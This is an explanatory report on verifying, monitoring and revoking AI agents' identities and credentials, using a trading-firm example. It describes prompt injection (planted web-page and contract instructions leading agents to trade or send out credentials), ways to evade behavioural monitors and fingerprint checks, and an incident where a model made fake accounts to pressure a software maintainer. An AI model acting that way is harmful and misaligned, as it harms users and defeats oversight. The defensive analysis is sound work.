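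The rules on signing keys respond to an attack in which foreign intruders obtained a cloud company's signing key for consumer accounts, forged tokens that government email systems accepted, and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Proof of possession alone would not have prevented this, because intruders with the issuer's key can issue a token tied to their own key pair. The guidance therefore tells organisations to limit each signing key to the narrowest practical area. A key that is valid outside a federally authorized environment must not sign tokens inside one.

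Software uses refresh tokens to obtain new access tokens without another login. For non-human use, the December 2025 draft of *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) recommends combining refresh tokens with device registration and monitoring for signs of theft, and adding proof of possession where possible. A reconciliation agent that runs every night for months would need these protections, since a thief could use a stolen refresh token to obtain new access tokens long after the first had expired.

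Mascellino reports that the final guidance explicitly applies to AI agents that use signed tokens. It doesn't cover the wider risks of agents' access, for which NIST and CISA are still developing separate guidelines. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* that the guidance's main scope also excludes credentials that don't rely on public-key signatures. These include ordinary API keys, so the guidance is of little use to the many MCP servers that depend on them until their developers switch to signed tokens.

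## Re-checking a running system and withdrawing its access

The trading agent's access token lasts until 4 p.m. Suppose the firm discovers at 10:42 a.m. that one of its 120 trading instances is following instructions planted in a web page. That instance still has the right key and an unexpired token, so its next order will pass all of the broker's signature checks. The firm needs ways to re-check its agents while they run, and to get other companies to stop accepting any that has been compromised.

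### Four meanings of "continuous"

NIST's approach begins with zero trust, the principle that trust "is never granted implicitly but must be continually evaluated". Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, compare implicit trust to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then move freely around the boarding area. A zero-trust network instead puts the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. A policy engine decides which people and software get access, and an enforcement point, such as the broker's gateway, opens or closes the connection.

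The publication leaves the frequency of checks to each organisation. A time limit, a request for a new resource or suspicious activity can all trigger another check, and the evaluation behind a session may have happened only "sometime recently". Rose and colleagues also called it an open issue how AI agents that help run such a network should authenticate themselves. For a system with no user to log in again, "continuous" can mean four different things:

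| Meaning | What happens | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a credential | The issuer replaces a certificate or token before it expires | An agent whose registration has ended | An intruder on the approved agent's machine |
| Repeating attestation | A verifier compares a fresh measurement with the approved one | Altered software, weights or settings | Planted instructions, and attacks that leave the measured files unchanged |
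| Reassessing risk | A service weighs new reports about the agent, its key and its machine | A reported theft, a machine that breaks policy, unusual activity | Anything nobody notices or reports |
| Deciding each action afresh | A service checks current permissions just before an action takes effect | Authority that has shrunk or ended since approval | A harmful action within the current limits |

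A vendor that advertises continuous authentication may offer any one of these. Only the risk reassessment is likely to catch the instance that read the planted page, and only if its orders look unusual enough for someone to raise an alarm.

Making a new decision about each action matters most when time passes between approval and execution. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives an agent's current authority a version number, called an epoch. Suppose an order is approved under epoch 41 and waits in a queue. If the agent's trading limit then falls, which market conditions alone can cause, the epoch advances to 42. A gateway at the end of the queue rejects the order because it carries the old number, and the order then needs a new decision. Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. The results are evidence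 that the mechanism works as intended, but not that it would work in a live market.

Checking an agent's authority before each operation slows the agent down. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a gateway that does this for cloud systems, which added 28 milliseconds per operation on Kubernetes and 137 on Amazon's cloud. Most of the delay came from checking whether the target system had changed and from creating a credential for the operation. Signature verification and related checks took under 0.3 milliseconds. An agent that acts five times a second has 200 milliseconds per action and could tolerate either delay, but a high-speed trading program could not.

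### How much a short lifetime helps

A thief who copies a bearer token at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left to use it. If the token lasts $L$ seconds and the thief performs $r$ actions a second, the average number of actions is $rL/2$. At five actions a second:

| Protection | Average time for the thief | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 30 minutes | 9,000 |
| Five-minute token | 2.5 minutes | 750 |
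| Revocation signal that takes effect after ten seconds | 10 seconds | 50 |

The figure of 50 assumes that somebody notices the theft immediately. Let $D$ be the time from the theft until the service starts rejecting the token. The thief has to stop at that point or when the token expires, whichever comes first. For $D \le L$, the average time available is

$$D - \frac{D^2}{2L}$$

If the firm takes 20 minutes to notice the theft and ten seconds to act, $D$ is 1,210 seconds, and the thief can take about 5,000 actions with a one-hour token. With a five-minute token, the thief can take 750 on average, even if nobody notices. To do better with one-hour tokens, the firm would have to detect the theft and cut off the thief within about two and a half minutes.

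Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. This works for a copied token but not for a compromised machine, because an intruder who controls the host can wait for SPIRE's helper program to deliver each new certificate. Even a key held in hardware remains usable on that machine. The firm has to notice the intrusion and block renewal, and the last credential then works only until it expires.

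### Shared Signals and CAEP

The firm that discovers a problem and the broker that must act on it usually run different software, so they need a common format for warnings. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework provides the channel for sending them, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines a set of messages. The final versions of both date from August 2025, and the OpenID Foundation (2025) announced their approval that September.

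Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, call the sending side a transmitter and the other side a receiver. In the trading example, the exchange would work like this:

1. The broker asks the firm's identity server for a stream of events and chooses the event types and agents it wants to follow.
2. When something changes, the identity server signs a message naming the agent and the event.
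3. The server pushes the message to an address the broker has supplied, or keeps it until the broker next polls for messages.
4. The broker verifies the signature and decides how to respond.

If the firm cancels one instance's certificate, the message could contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://identity.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://api.broker.example",
  "iat": 1796380925,
  "jti": "a-unique-message-number",
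  "sub_id": { "format": "opaque", "id": "trading-agent-02" },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/credential-change": {
      "credential_type": "x509",
      "change_type": "revoke",
      "x509_serial": "4f2a91",
      "event_timestamp": 1796380920
    }
  }
}
```

The serial number matters because all 120 trading instances share one name. The framework has standard fields for a user, device, session, application and customer organisation, but none for a running instance, although the parties can add one. In a message that combines several of these fields, an omitted field matches any value. A firm that leaves out the serial number could therefore cut off far more agents than it intended.

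Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight event types. Their abstract mentions "human or robotic users", but several of the definitions assume that somebody has logged in:

| Event | What it reports | Use for an agent without a user session |
|---|---|---|
| Credential change | Somebody created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential | Cancel a certificate |
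| Token claims change | A fact stated in a token has changed | Lower an order limit |
| Device compliance change | A device now meets, or no longer meets, policy | Report a server that fails attestation |
| Risk level change | Risk is now low, medium or high | Report suspicious activity |
| Session revoked | A session has ended early | Only if the service keeps a session for the agent |
| Session established | A new session has begun | None |
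| Session presented | The sender has seen a session in use | None |
| Assurance level change | The login method has become stronger or weaker since the user first logged in | None |

Four of the eight events therefore apply directly. None of them is for reporting that a delegation has ended, so the firm and broker would have to express that as a changed token claim or agree on their own event. The listed credential types include passwords, certificates and passkey devices but not API keys, though the two sides can agree to add others.

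The framework lets each deployment decide whether a message is merely information or requires the broker to enforce it. Kasselman and colleagues' draft for agents is stricter. Under it, a recipient should reduce access, for example by ending connections, discarding stored tokens or making the access decision again. It must not keep using a stored approval that a warning has made invalid. The draft requires action "without undue delay" but sets no specific time limit, so a firm that wants action within ten seconds has to put that in its contract with the broker.

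Messages can also go missing. If either side pauses a stream, the transmitter should keep the waiting events but may drop some. If a broker receives nothing for a week, there may be nothing to report, or the connection may have failed. The broker should regularly request a test message, called a verification event, to check that the connection works.

Work to make products compatible is unfinished. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers session revocation, credential changes and device compliance, but does not require every product to support all three. The working group decided in September to revise the text and restart the reviews, according to the Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). Firms buying a product now should ask which events it sends and how it responds to the ones it receives.

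### How long revocation takes in practice

Ten seconds is realistic for some credentials but not for others. Leon (2026) ran ten trials for the security company Aikido, described in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each trial, he created a Google API key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until every request had failed for several minutes.

| Credential or system | Time until it stopped working |
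|---|---|
| Google API keys | About 8 to 23 minutes, median about 16 |
| Newer keys for Google's Gemini models | About 1 minute |
| Google service account keys | About 5 seconds |
| Amazon access keys, in earlier research that Leon cites | 4 seconds |
| Gateway in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, polling every 5 seconds | 2.6 seconds on average, 5.2 at most |

Deletions reached Google's servers at different times, so a deleted key worked unpredictably. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Google nevertheless told users who deleted a key that it could no longer be used. The company first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Leon advises assuming that deleting such a key takes 30 minutes and watching its use throughout.

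The other two Google results suggest that the delay comes from the design of the older keys and not from Google's scale, since newer Gemini keys and service account keys also work at that scale. A deleted key that works on and off for 16 minutes could be more useful to a thief than an unrevoked token that lasts five minutes. The gateway's average of 2.6 seconds is about what you would expect from polling every five seconds, because a revocation at a random moment waits half the interval on average.

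### Load, outages and systems that are offline

If each of the 120 trading instances renews a token every five minutes, the issuer handles 0.4 renewals a second. If the broker instead checks every order with the issuer and each instance sends five orders a second, the issuer handles 600 queries a second. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the extra network step acceptable in most cases, because it lets a service discover a revocation before acting. With short-lived tokens, the service doesn't have to query the issuer for every action, but the agent has to wait whenever it refreshes a token.

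Repeating attestation can take longer than renewing a token. A model server that needs 50 seconds to hash its weights would spend a sixth of its time hashing if it hashed them every five minutes. It could reuse the earlier result, but the new report would then contain no fresh evidence about the weights. A sensible compromise is to check the small files at each renewal and the weights only when the server loads them or on a slower schedule.

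Frequent checks also make the checking service a point of failure. Rose and colleagues warn that an attack or an operator's mistake that cuts off the policy engine could stop a whole enterprise from working, and they suggest running copies in several places. Shorter credential lifetimes limit what a thief can do but leave the firm less time to repair its issuer. If agents renew when half the lifetime remains, they can keep working through any issuer outage of up to 30 minutes with one-hour credentials, but only two and a half minutes with five-minute credentials.

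A service that cannot reach the issuer must either fail open, accepting requests it cannot fully check, or fail closed, refusing them. The gateway in *Sovereign Execution Broker* fails closed. In 1,000 tests that cut it off from the revocation service, it rejected every request once its stored information had expired. Failing open would give a credential thief a reason to block revocation messages, but failing closed lets anyone who can disable the issuer stop the business.

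One rule for every action is usually too crude. During an outage, the broker could refuse new orders from the trading agent but still let it cancel open ones, because cancelling reduces the firm's exposure. A research agent that reads public filings could keep working for another hour. A hospital archive could refuse the X-ray classifier's requests if radiologists can read the scans without its scores. A drone in flight can't simply stop, so its operator has to decide in advance what it may do without a fresh check.

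A system cannot receive a revocation while it is offline. For a 40-minute drone flight through areas without coverage, an operator could issue a credential that lasts 45 minutes and covers only that route. A cancellation would take effect when the drone reconnects or when the credential expires. The relying party may also be offline. An automatic depot door without a connection can only check credentials against the last cancellation list it downloaded, and its owner has to decide how old that list may be before the door refuses everyone.

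### From alarm to confirmed stop

Revoking a token doesn't necessarily stop the work it authorized. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a controller receives a successful response to its request to cancel a task, revokes the task's token and detects that the local process has exited. All three observations are correct, but a queue elsewhere has already accepted a message from the task, and a remote program can still act on it.

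Stop controls in agent software have similar gaps. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, measured these gaps in several frameworks. According to Zhu and Wang's summary, some tasks kept running after a cancellation or timeout, some ran again, and some stop commands affected neighbouring tasks. The Model Context Protocol also treats cancellation as a request, so an acknowledgement does not prove that the work has ended.

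Suppose the compromised trading instance has hired an execution agent at another company, placed eight orders that are waiting in the broker's queue and scheduled another order for 15:30. A procedure based on Zhu and Wang's protocol could run as follows:

1. At 10:42, an engineer confirms the alarm and uses the logs to list everything the instance has started.
2. The firm blocks renewal of the instance's certificate and has the broker's authorization server refuse it new tokens and delegations. This has to come before the cancellations, or the instance could hire another agent while the team is stopping the first.
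3. The firm's identity server sends the credential-change event to the broker and the execution agent's company. Both discard any approvals they have stored for the instance.
4. Each company sets up a barrier at the last point before an action takes effect. The broker now checks each waiting order as it leaves the queue and rejects any that depends on the old authority.
5. Each company reports which actions took effect before its barrier and which it rejected. The broker reports three completed orders and five rejected ones.
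6. The firm compares these reports with its list from the first step, including any messages that were travelling between the companies when the barriers went up.

The result can be "quiescent" (nothing can still act on the old authority), "not quiescent" (something can) or "indeterminate". If the service holding the 15:30 order does not respond, the result is indeterminate. Zhu and Wang do not allow a timeout to count as success, so the firm should have the broker block the order before 15:30.

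In their small test suite, an action scheduled earlier still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired its central authority. In the runs that added a barrier, the system rejected the late action, even after a restart. The tests involved no outside providers, so they do not show how many real services could set up such a barrier. Services that offer no way to query or block old work will leave the result indeterminate.

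Sub-agents need an automatic way to lose their authority when their parent does. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which a parent must regularly prove that it is still active. Its sub-agents lose their authority when the proofs stop, which limits how long they can act without it. An intruder who controls the parent can keep sending the proofs, so the firm still has to cut off the parent first.

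Cancelling every sub-agent can also go too far. If the execution agent also works for another trading desk under a separate delegation, the firm should cancel only its own delegation. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revoking single delegations, requires that an agent stay active if it has another valid source of authority. It also requires services to evaluate simultaneous cancellations together. Otherwise, if both desks withdraw at the same moment, a service could process each withdrawal separately, treat the agent as still authorized by the other desk each time, and leave it running. Zhu and Wang add that any work that continues must switch explicitly to the remaining authority, or an order from the compromised instance could remain in force under the other desk's name.

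An automatic response would be faster than waiting for the engineer in the first step, but Rose and colleagues warn that automated enforcement can mistake harmless activity for an attack. The firm could let software suspend new orders immediately and leave the full revocation to a person. A false alarm would then interrupt trading for a few minutes instead of requiring a search through every delegated task.

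The firm may still be responsible for the orders after a technical stop. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, at common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority but does not by itself release the principal, here the firm, from dealings with third parties. If the firm has presented the agent as authorized, it remains bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. The firm should therefore keep proof of when it sent the warning and when the broker received it. Revocation also does not undo the three completed orders, so the trader has to decide whether to sell the shares.

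## Recognising a system by its behaviour

The firm could not have cut off its compromised trading instance without an alarm, and only the agent's actions could have triggered one. Services already monitor people's typing rhythm for signs of account takeover. Researchers disagree about whether an agent's behaviour can reveal a takeover in the same way.

### Two views of agent behaviour

*Fortifying the Agentic Web* expects agents to be easier to recognise by their behaviour than people. Agents work towards programmed objectives, so an operator may be able to define and monitor their normal behaviour more precisely. People's behaviour varies a great deal, and *LABBA* (2026), a proposal for behavioural authentication with language models, lists stress, fatigue and the position of the device among the causes. Monitoring people still works to some extent. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication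 via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026) cites equal error rates of 6.1% to 6.9% for 59 phone users, based on touch, gestures, movement and power consumption.

Otsuka and colleagues take the opposite view, concluding that behaviour "cannot be used as an identity signal" because an agent's actions vary even when the prompt does not. Valenzuela, in *The Agent Identity Problem*, adds that agents fit neither of the patterns that security teams know. An agent may not have an employee's schedule and physical limits, or make only a few kinds of request from the same addresses, as a service account usually does.

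Otsuka and colleagues conclude more than their premise supports. An agent whose single actions vary may still have a stable pattern over many actions, just as a die's loading is hard to detect from one roll but clear after two hundred. Whether such patterns are stable and distinctive enough to identify an agent has to be measured.

### Baselines of what an agent does

A baseline is a record of normal behaviour to compare with later activity. Valenzuela recommends recording how much an agent requests, when, from which services and in what order. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* adds its use of computing resources and its style of decision-making. It puts the measurements into a list of numbers, $b(t)$, and computes the distance from the baseline $b_0$:

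$$D(t) = \lVert b(t) - b_0 \rVert$$

A distance above a set threshold triggers further identity checks.

The distance depends on the units used for each measurement. Suppose a trading instance normally sends 30 orders an hour, averaging $8,000 each, and today it sends 40, averaging $11,000. The raw distance is about 3,000, so the change in the number of orders hardly affects it. If the usual variation is 5 orders and $1,000, the firm can divide each change by its usual variation. The changes become 2 and 3, and the distance is $\sqrt{2^2+3^2} \approx 3.6$.

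Totals can also look normal when an agent acts in the wrong order. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds profiles from sequences of tool calls. One of the test agents reads a patient's symptoms and recommends hospital departments. The detector first checks whether the agent called its tools in a familiar order. It then uses a language model to check whether the calls make sense together. An agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check but fails the second.

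The researchers collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs from the clinic agent, and the same numbers from an agent that handles purchasing requests. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, the detector caught 96.3% of abnormal clinic runs and 93.3% of abnormal purchasing runs. The same model without the profiles caught 77.7% and 75.7%. The published scores imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 3% of normal clinic runs and 7% of normal purchasing runs. In an attack exercise at a technology company, the detector found 132 of 140 altered sequences.

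A baseline of this kind describes a job. All 120 trading instances do the same job, so it can't tell one from another, and it would also fit an exact copy running on a thief's computer. (A drone has physical signals as well, such as its flight pattern and radio transmissions.)

### Which model is answering

Language-model fingerprinting means trying to identify a model from its answers alone. Several methods exploit the fact that each model is biased in its own way when asked to choose at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

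The full test had ten such tasks, including naming a colour and flipping a coin, in four languages. Bruckner put these 40 questions to 165 models, usually 30 times each, and compared the answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the shares of each answer from the two models, and $H$ is entropy, which measures in bits how spread out the answers are. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models have no answer in common. If one model always says 42 and the other says 42 half the time and 37 the other half of the time, the result is about 0.31.

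The median was 0.075 for two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 for different models. Individual answers varied, but the pattern was stable enough to help identify the model. Bruckner then scored the method like a biometric and found an equal error rate of 7.3% with all 40 questions, or 10.6% with eight questions and about 120 queries. These rates are close to those for phone users, although none of the models was trying to imitate another.

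A single request can be enough to identify a model. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, for 294 numbers between 1 and 355. Their classifier named the right model for 92.7% of 756 test answers, and for 97.1% when it combined four answers. Given only the first 32 numbers of one answer, it was right 50.3% of the time. Of its 55 mistakes on single answers, 37 confused two models from the same developer.

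The classifier could only choose from a fixed list of 51 models, and the researchers did not control the system prompts behind the services they queried. A company's agent may run on a model outside that list and will normally have a long system prompt.

### New prompts, fine-tuning and unknown models

*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) measured how the prompt affects methods for identifying a model. Each method had to pick the right model from 27 candidates, in tests that ran 12 models under 18 prompts, such as those for a shopping assistant and a museum guide. Three earlier methods, which used reference answers collected under a general prompt, were right in 7.5% to 48.1% of cases.

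AdaptPrint reached 80.6% by starting from the service's own answers. It sends the service a question suited to its job, gives the first part of the answer to each candidate and checks whose continuation is closest to the original. It also compares the candidates' own full answers and their replies to a follow-up question. The 80.6% result combines three starting questions, and each question alone gave between 56.0% and 65.7%.

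Better reference answers also help. The best earlier method rose from 48.1% to 78.2% when its references also covered the other prompts and there were only 12 candidates. The trading firm knows its own prompts, so it can collect references under the conditions it wants to check.

A method that ignores the prompt has a drawback for the firm, whose research and trading agents use the same model. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, set out to tell such configurations apart. They asked for random sequences of two symbols and applied statistical tests that NIST publishes for random-number generators. With 32 sequences, the method picked the right one of 237 configurations of 25 models 77% of the time. Some changes were much easier to recognise than others:

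| Configuration | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| No standing prompt, low randomness setting (0.4) | 97.7% |
| No standing prompt, high randomness setting (1.0) | 71.5% |
| Prompt known to increase harmful answers | 86.2% |
| Prompt giving the model a conservative persona | 57.3% |
| Prompt giving the model a liberal persona | 55.0% |
| Weights edited to disable refusals | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can erase the signs of a model's origin. Bruckner found that an Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 answered more like Qwen models than like any Llama model. How a model is served can also change its answers. In 10 of 34 cases where two providers offered the same model, their answers differed by more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. The cause could be an update or compressed weights rather than fraud.

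Systems missing from the reference list are the hardest to recognise, and an attacker's substitute may well be one. When Richardeau and colleagues held back 10% of their configurations, the method flagged 41% of the samples from those configurations as unknown, and only 23% of its "unknown" verdicts were correct. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on how many tokens a service counts in each prompt. It worked perfectly during development, but on models held back for the final test, it could assess only half the cases and recognised half of the related pairs among those.

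Bruckner's error rates also exclude models that always reason before answering, because their answers come from a different process. The rates are therefore weak evidence about agents built on such models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) considers fingerprints taken from a model's answers less reliable than those taken from its internals, because answers are more random. A firm that can hash the weights should do so, and reserve fingerprinting for models that an outside vendor hosts.

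### Challenge questions

An operator can ask an agent such questions while it is working. The random-number questions could be one of the consistency tests that *Fortifying the Agentic Web* proposes, since the model's usual answers are known.

Meng and colleagues describe an earlier method in which a developer fine-tunes a model to give a predefined reply to a secret prompt. The pair works like a password, so anyone who sees both can program a substitute to give the same reply.

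A dishonest provider that recognises a test question could send it to the genuine model and pass on the answer, while a cheaper model handles everything else. Bruckner suggests varying the wording so that the questions resemble ordinary traffic, but has not yet tested how rewording affects the fingerprint. A correct answer shows that the genuine model is reachable, but another model could still have chosen the trade. Unlike a correct answer, a signature from the agent's key can be tied to a particular order.

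Agents with a narrow job may also refuse to answer off-topic test questions. Li and colleagues ran test questions through a filter that companies use to keep assistants on topic. The filter rejected 133 of 144 questions from one earlier method, but only 3 of 54 from AdaptPrint, which tailors its questions to each service.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the firm compares each trading instance with its baseline once a minute, and 1% of checks on healthy instances raise a false alarm. At 1,440 checks a day, each healthy instance would cause about 14 false alarms a day, and 120 of them would cause about 1,700.

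Suppose that one check in 10,000 falls on a compromised agent, and the detector catches 95% of those. Out of a million checks, 100 fall on compromised agents and produce 95 real alarms. The other 999,900 produce 9,999 false ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of checks that fall on a compromised agent, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

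$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $d$ at 95%, the results are:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per agent per day | Real alarms if 1 check in 10,000 is on a compromised agent | Real alarms if 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 0.9% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 8.7% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.14 | 49% | 99% |

Catching every compromised agent would raise the first figure only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms helps far more.

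A detector can look better in a test than in real use when abnormal runs are more common in the test. In Liu and colleagues' clinic test, about 97% of alarms were real, but their scores imply that half of the test runs were abnormal. If one run in 10,000 were abnormal, about 0.3% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

The firm could wait for two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.01% and the detector would still catch 90% of compromised agents, so nearly half of the double alarms would be real. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a turbulent market could make every healthy agent look unusual for hours.

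These figures are a strong reason not to cut off an agent at every alarm. If each alarm stopped an agent for five minutes, a healthy one would lose 72 minutes a day. An attacker could also stop the firm's trading by feeding its agents odd data, without stealing anything.

A step-up check, which requires further proof of identity, is a better first response. The agent can sign a fresh number and have its software measured again. Fourteen extra checks a day add little load, and they do not cause consent fatigue because no person has to respond to them.

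However, passing a step-up check does not clear the agent. The compromised trading instance would pass because it has the right key and the approved software. If the firm closed an alarm whenever the agent passed, it would dismiss the real alarm along with about a hundred false ones. The firm should also limit what the agent can do until another program has compared its recent orders with its instructions. People can then review only the cases that remain suspicious, since spending two minutes on each of the 1,700 daily alarms would take 57 hours.

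Cutting off an agent immediately makes sense when it produces a signal that healthy agents almost never produce. Valenzuela recommends honey tokens, which are decoy credentials that no agent has a legitimate reason to access. A trade order from a research agent, which has no permission to trade, would be a similarly clear signal.

### The right system can misbehave

An alarm can raise two different questions: whether this is still the same system, and whether it is behaving properly. The answers can combine in four ways:

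| | Behaves properly | Misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Approved agent | An ordinary trading day | The agent follows planted instructions |
| Substitute | A vendor's cheaper model does the job well | A thief places orders with a stolen key |

In Valenzuela's example, a user asks an approved agent to summarize a vendor's contract. The contract contains hidden instructions to send any credentials the agent holds to an outside address. The agent obeys, the user receives a normal summary, and the security team gets no alert.

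A substitute model can behave well for a long time. Bruckner cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the developer's weights. Customers may have been satisfied with those answers, but the substitution still matters to a firm that tested and approved a different model, because its test results may no longer apply.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking an agent's running behaviour against the model it declared. This could expose a swapped model even if an attacker controlled the organisation that issued the agent's credentials. But it works only if the substitute behaves differently in the ways the system measures, and a thief who has studied the agent's logs could keep to its usual order sizes and hours.

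Other tools check only an agent's conduct. Otsuka and colleagues describe behavioural contracts, in which an agent's identity record includes rules about what the agent must and must not do. Software enforces these rules while the agent runs and can shut the agent down if it breaks one. Although the rules are part of the identity record, checking them does not reveal which system is obeying them. An agent that pursues the wrong goal without breaking a rule also passes the check.

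The distinction determines what the firm should do next. If a thief is using the trading agent's key, the firm has to cancel the key and find out how it leaked. If the genuine agent has read planted instructions, a new key will not help, and the firm has to inspect what the agent read and clear its memory. Checking the key and software straight after an alarm is therefore useful even when the agent passes, because a pass makes it less likely that a substitute is acting and directs the investigation towards the agent's inputs.

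### Updates and new baselines

People's typing changes gradually, but an agent's behaviour can change overnight when the firm installs a new model or rewrites the prompt. The monitoring software may then flag a legitimate update as a substitution. Each baseline should therefore apply to only one version of the agent. Bruckner says that operators must renew reference fingerprints after updates, but has not measured how far fingerprints drift over several months without an update.

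The firm can begin the new baseline before the release by running the new version on last month's tasks without letting it send orders. It can then move a few instances to the new version with lower order limits and keep comparing the others with the old baseline. The agent's owner approves the new baseline once those first instances have worked normally for a while. The firm should keep the old baseline in case it has to reinstall the earlier version.

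A model's fingerprint is quicker to renew than a record of its work. Running Bruckner's full set of questions cost an average of 21 cents per model, while the firm may need weeks of trading to learn what a normal month looks like.

Letting the baseline adjust itself every day would save this work, but an attacker could exploit the adjustments. If the system accepts a 1% increase in average order size each day, an attacker can raise the average to 2.7 times its original value in 100 days without triggering an alarm. The firm can allow small adjustments but also compare the agent with the baseline its owner last approved.

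Old patterns should expire as well. In Liu and colleagues' method, new runs can add relationships between tools to the profile but never invalidate earlier ones. A sequence that was normal for an old version could therefore remain acceptable after the new version stops using it. After a major update, it is safer to rebuild the profile from the new version's runs.

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* recommends fixing alarm thresholds before the final test, running that test on untouched data, and repeating the observations over time. A team that raises the threshold after an update until the alarms stop could hide a real problem.

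A reset should also require a recorded cause, such as a new hash on the firm's approved list. If behaviour changes while every version number stays the same, the firm should investigate before accepting the new pattern. If an outside vendor hosts the model, such a change may be the first sign that the vendor has replaced it.

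## Identifying systems across organisations

The trading firm can compare its own agents with a baseline and a list of approved hashes, but an outside company has neither. Suppose the firm's research agent finds a small company that sells shipping data and asks to buy a month of it. The agent presents a certificate for `spiffe://firm.example/research-agent-01`, signed by the firm's own SPIRE server. The data company has never dealt with that server, so it has no reason to trust the certificate. Otsuka and colleagues add that such a service has no shared vocabulary for the permissions in the agent's token.

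Most online services require strangers to open an account. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) describes an imaginary entrepreneur who has to fill in a web form, choose a password and enter a code from his phone before he can buy a domain name. Even services meant for software begin this way. An agent can get through these steps by using a person's details or inventing a person. In a July 2026 test, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (UK AI Security Institute, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026).

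### One exchange between issuer, holder and verifier

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that its owner can create without asking a central identity provider. Anyone can use it to look up a DID document, a short public file listing the keys that may sign for that name. The firm could call its agent:

`did:web:firm.example:research-agent-01`

Here `web` means that the document is on the firm's website. Other kinds of DID keep the keys on a blockchain.

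A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the owner of such a name. Suppose a trade association (the issuer) vouches for the research agent (the holder) to the data company (the verifier, which is the relying party here). The exchange could run as follows:

1. **Issue.** The association confirms that the firm controls the agent. It signs a credential containing the agent's DID, the firm's name, licence class and country, an expiry date and a position in a revocation list.
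2. **Challenge.** The data company sends the agent a number it has never used before.
3. **Presentation.** The agent's software returns the credential and the number, signed with the agent's key.
4. **Holder check.** The data company looks up the agent's public key and verifies the signature. It also confirms that the credential names this DID, since the agent could have copied another agent's credential.
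5. **Issuer check.** The data company verifies the association's signature and confirms that the association is on its own list of accepted issuers.
6. **Revocation check.** The data company confirms that the credential has not expired, then downloads the association's revocation list. The list has one bit per credential. If the agent's position is 48,213 and that bit is 1, the association has revoked the credential.

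A list covering 131,072 credentials takes only 16 kilobytes. The data company can download all of it, so the association does not learn which agent the company is dealing with. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) recommends such lists because they avoid "phone home" designs, in which every check goes back to the issuer. However, a downloaded list goes out of date, as it does for an offline depot door. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), calls for designers to explicitly choose how old such information may be. The choice would depend on how fast the agent acts and whether anyone can reverse a payment.

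The data company needs the firm's licence class but not its country. A format called SD-JWT lets the agent disclose only some fields. For each field with name $n$ and value $v$, the issuer picks a random number $s$ and computes

$$h = H(s, n, v)$$

where $H$ is a hash function. The issuer signs the list of hashes. The agent sends that list but reveals $s$, $n$ and $v$ only for the licence class, and the data company recomputes the hash and looks for it in the signed list. Without the random number, the data company could find the hidden country by hashing the name of every country in turn.

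Selective disclosure hides the other fields, but two data companies that compare records can still match the agent's DID, the issuer's signature and the position in the revocation list. The firm could ask for a batch of single-use credentials, each with a new DID and a new position. Otsuka and colleagues also describe zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that it holds a valid credential without revealing the credential.

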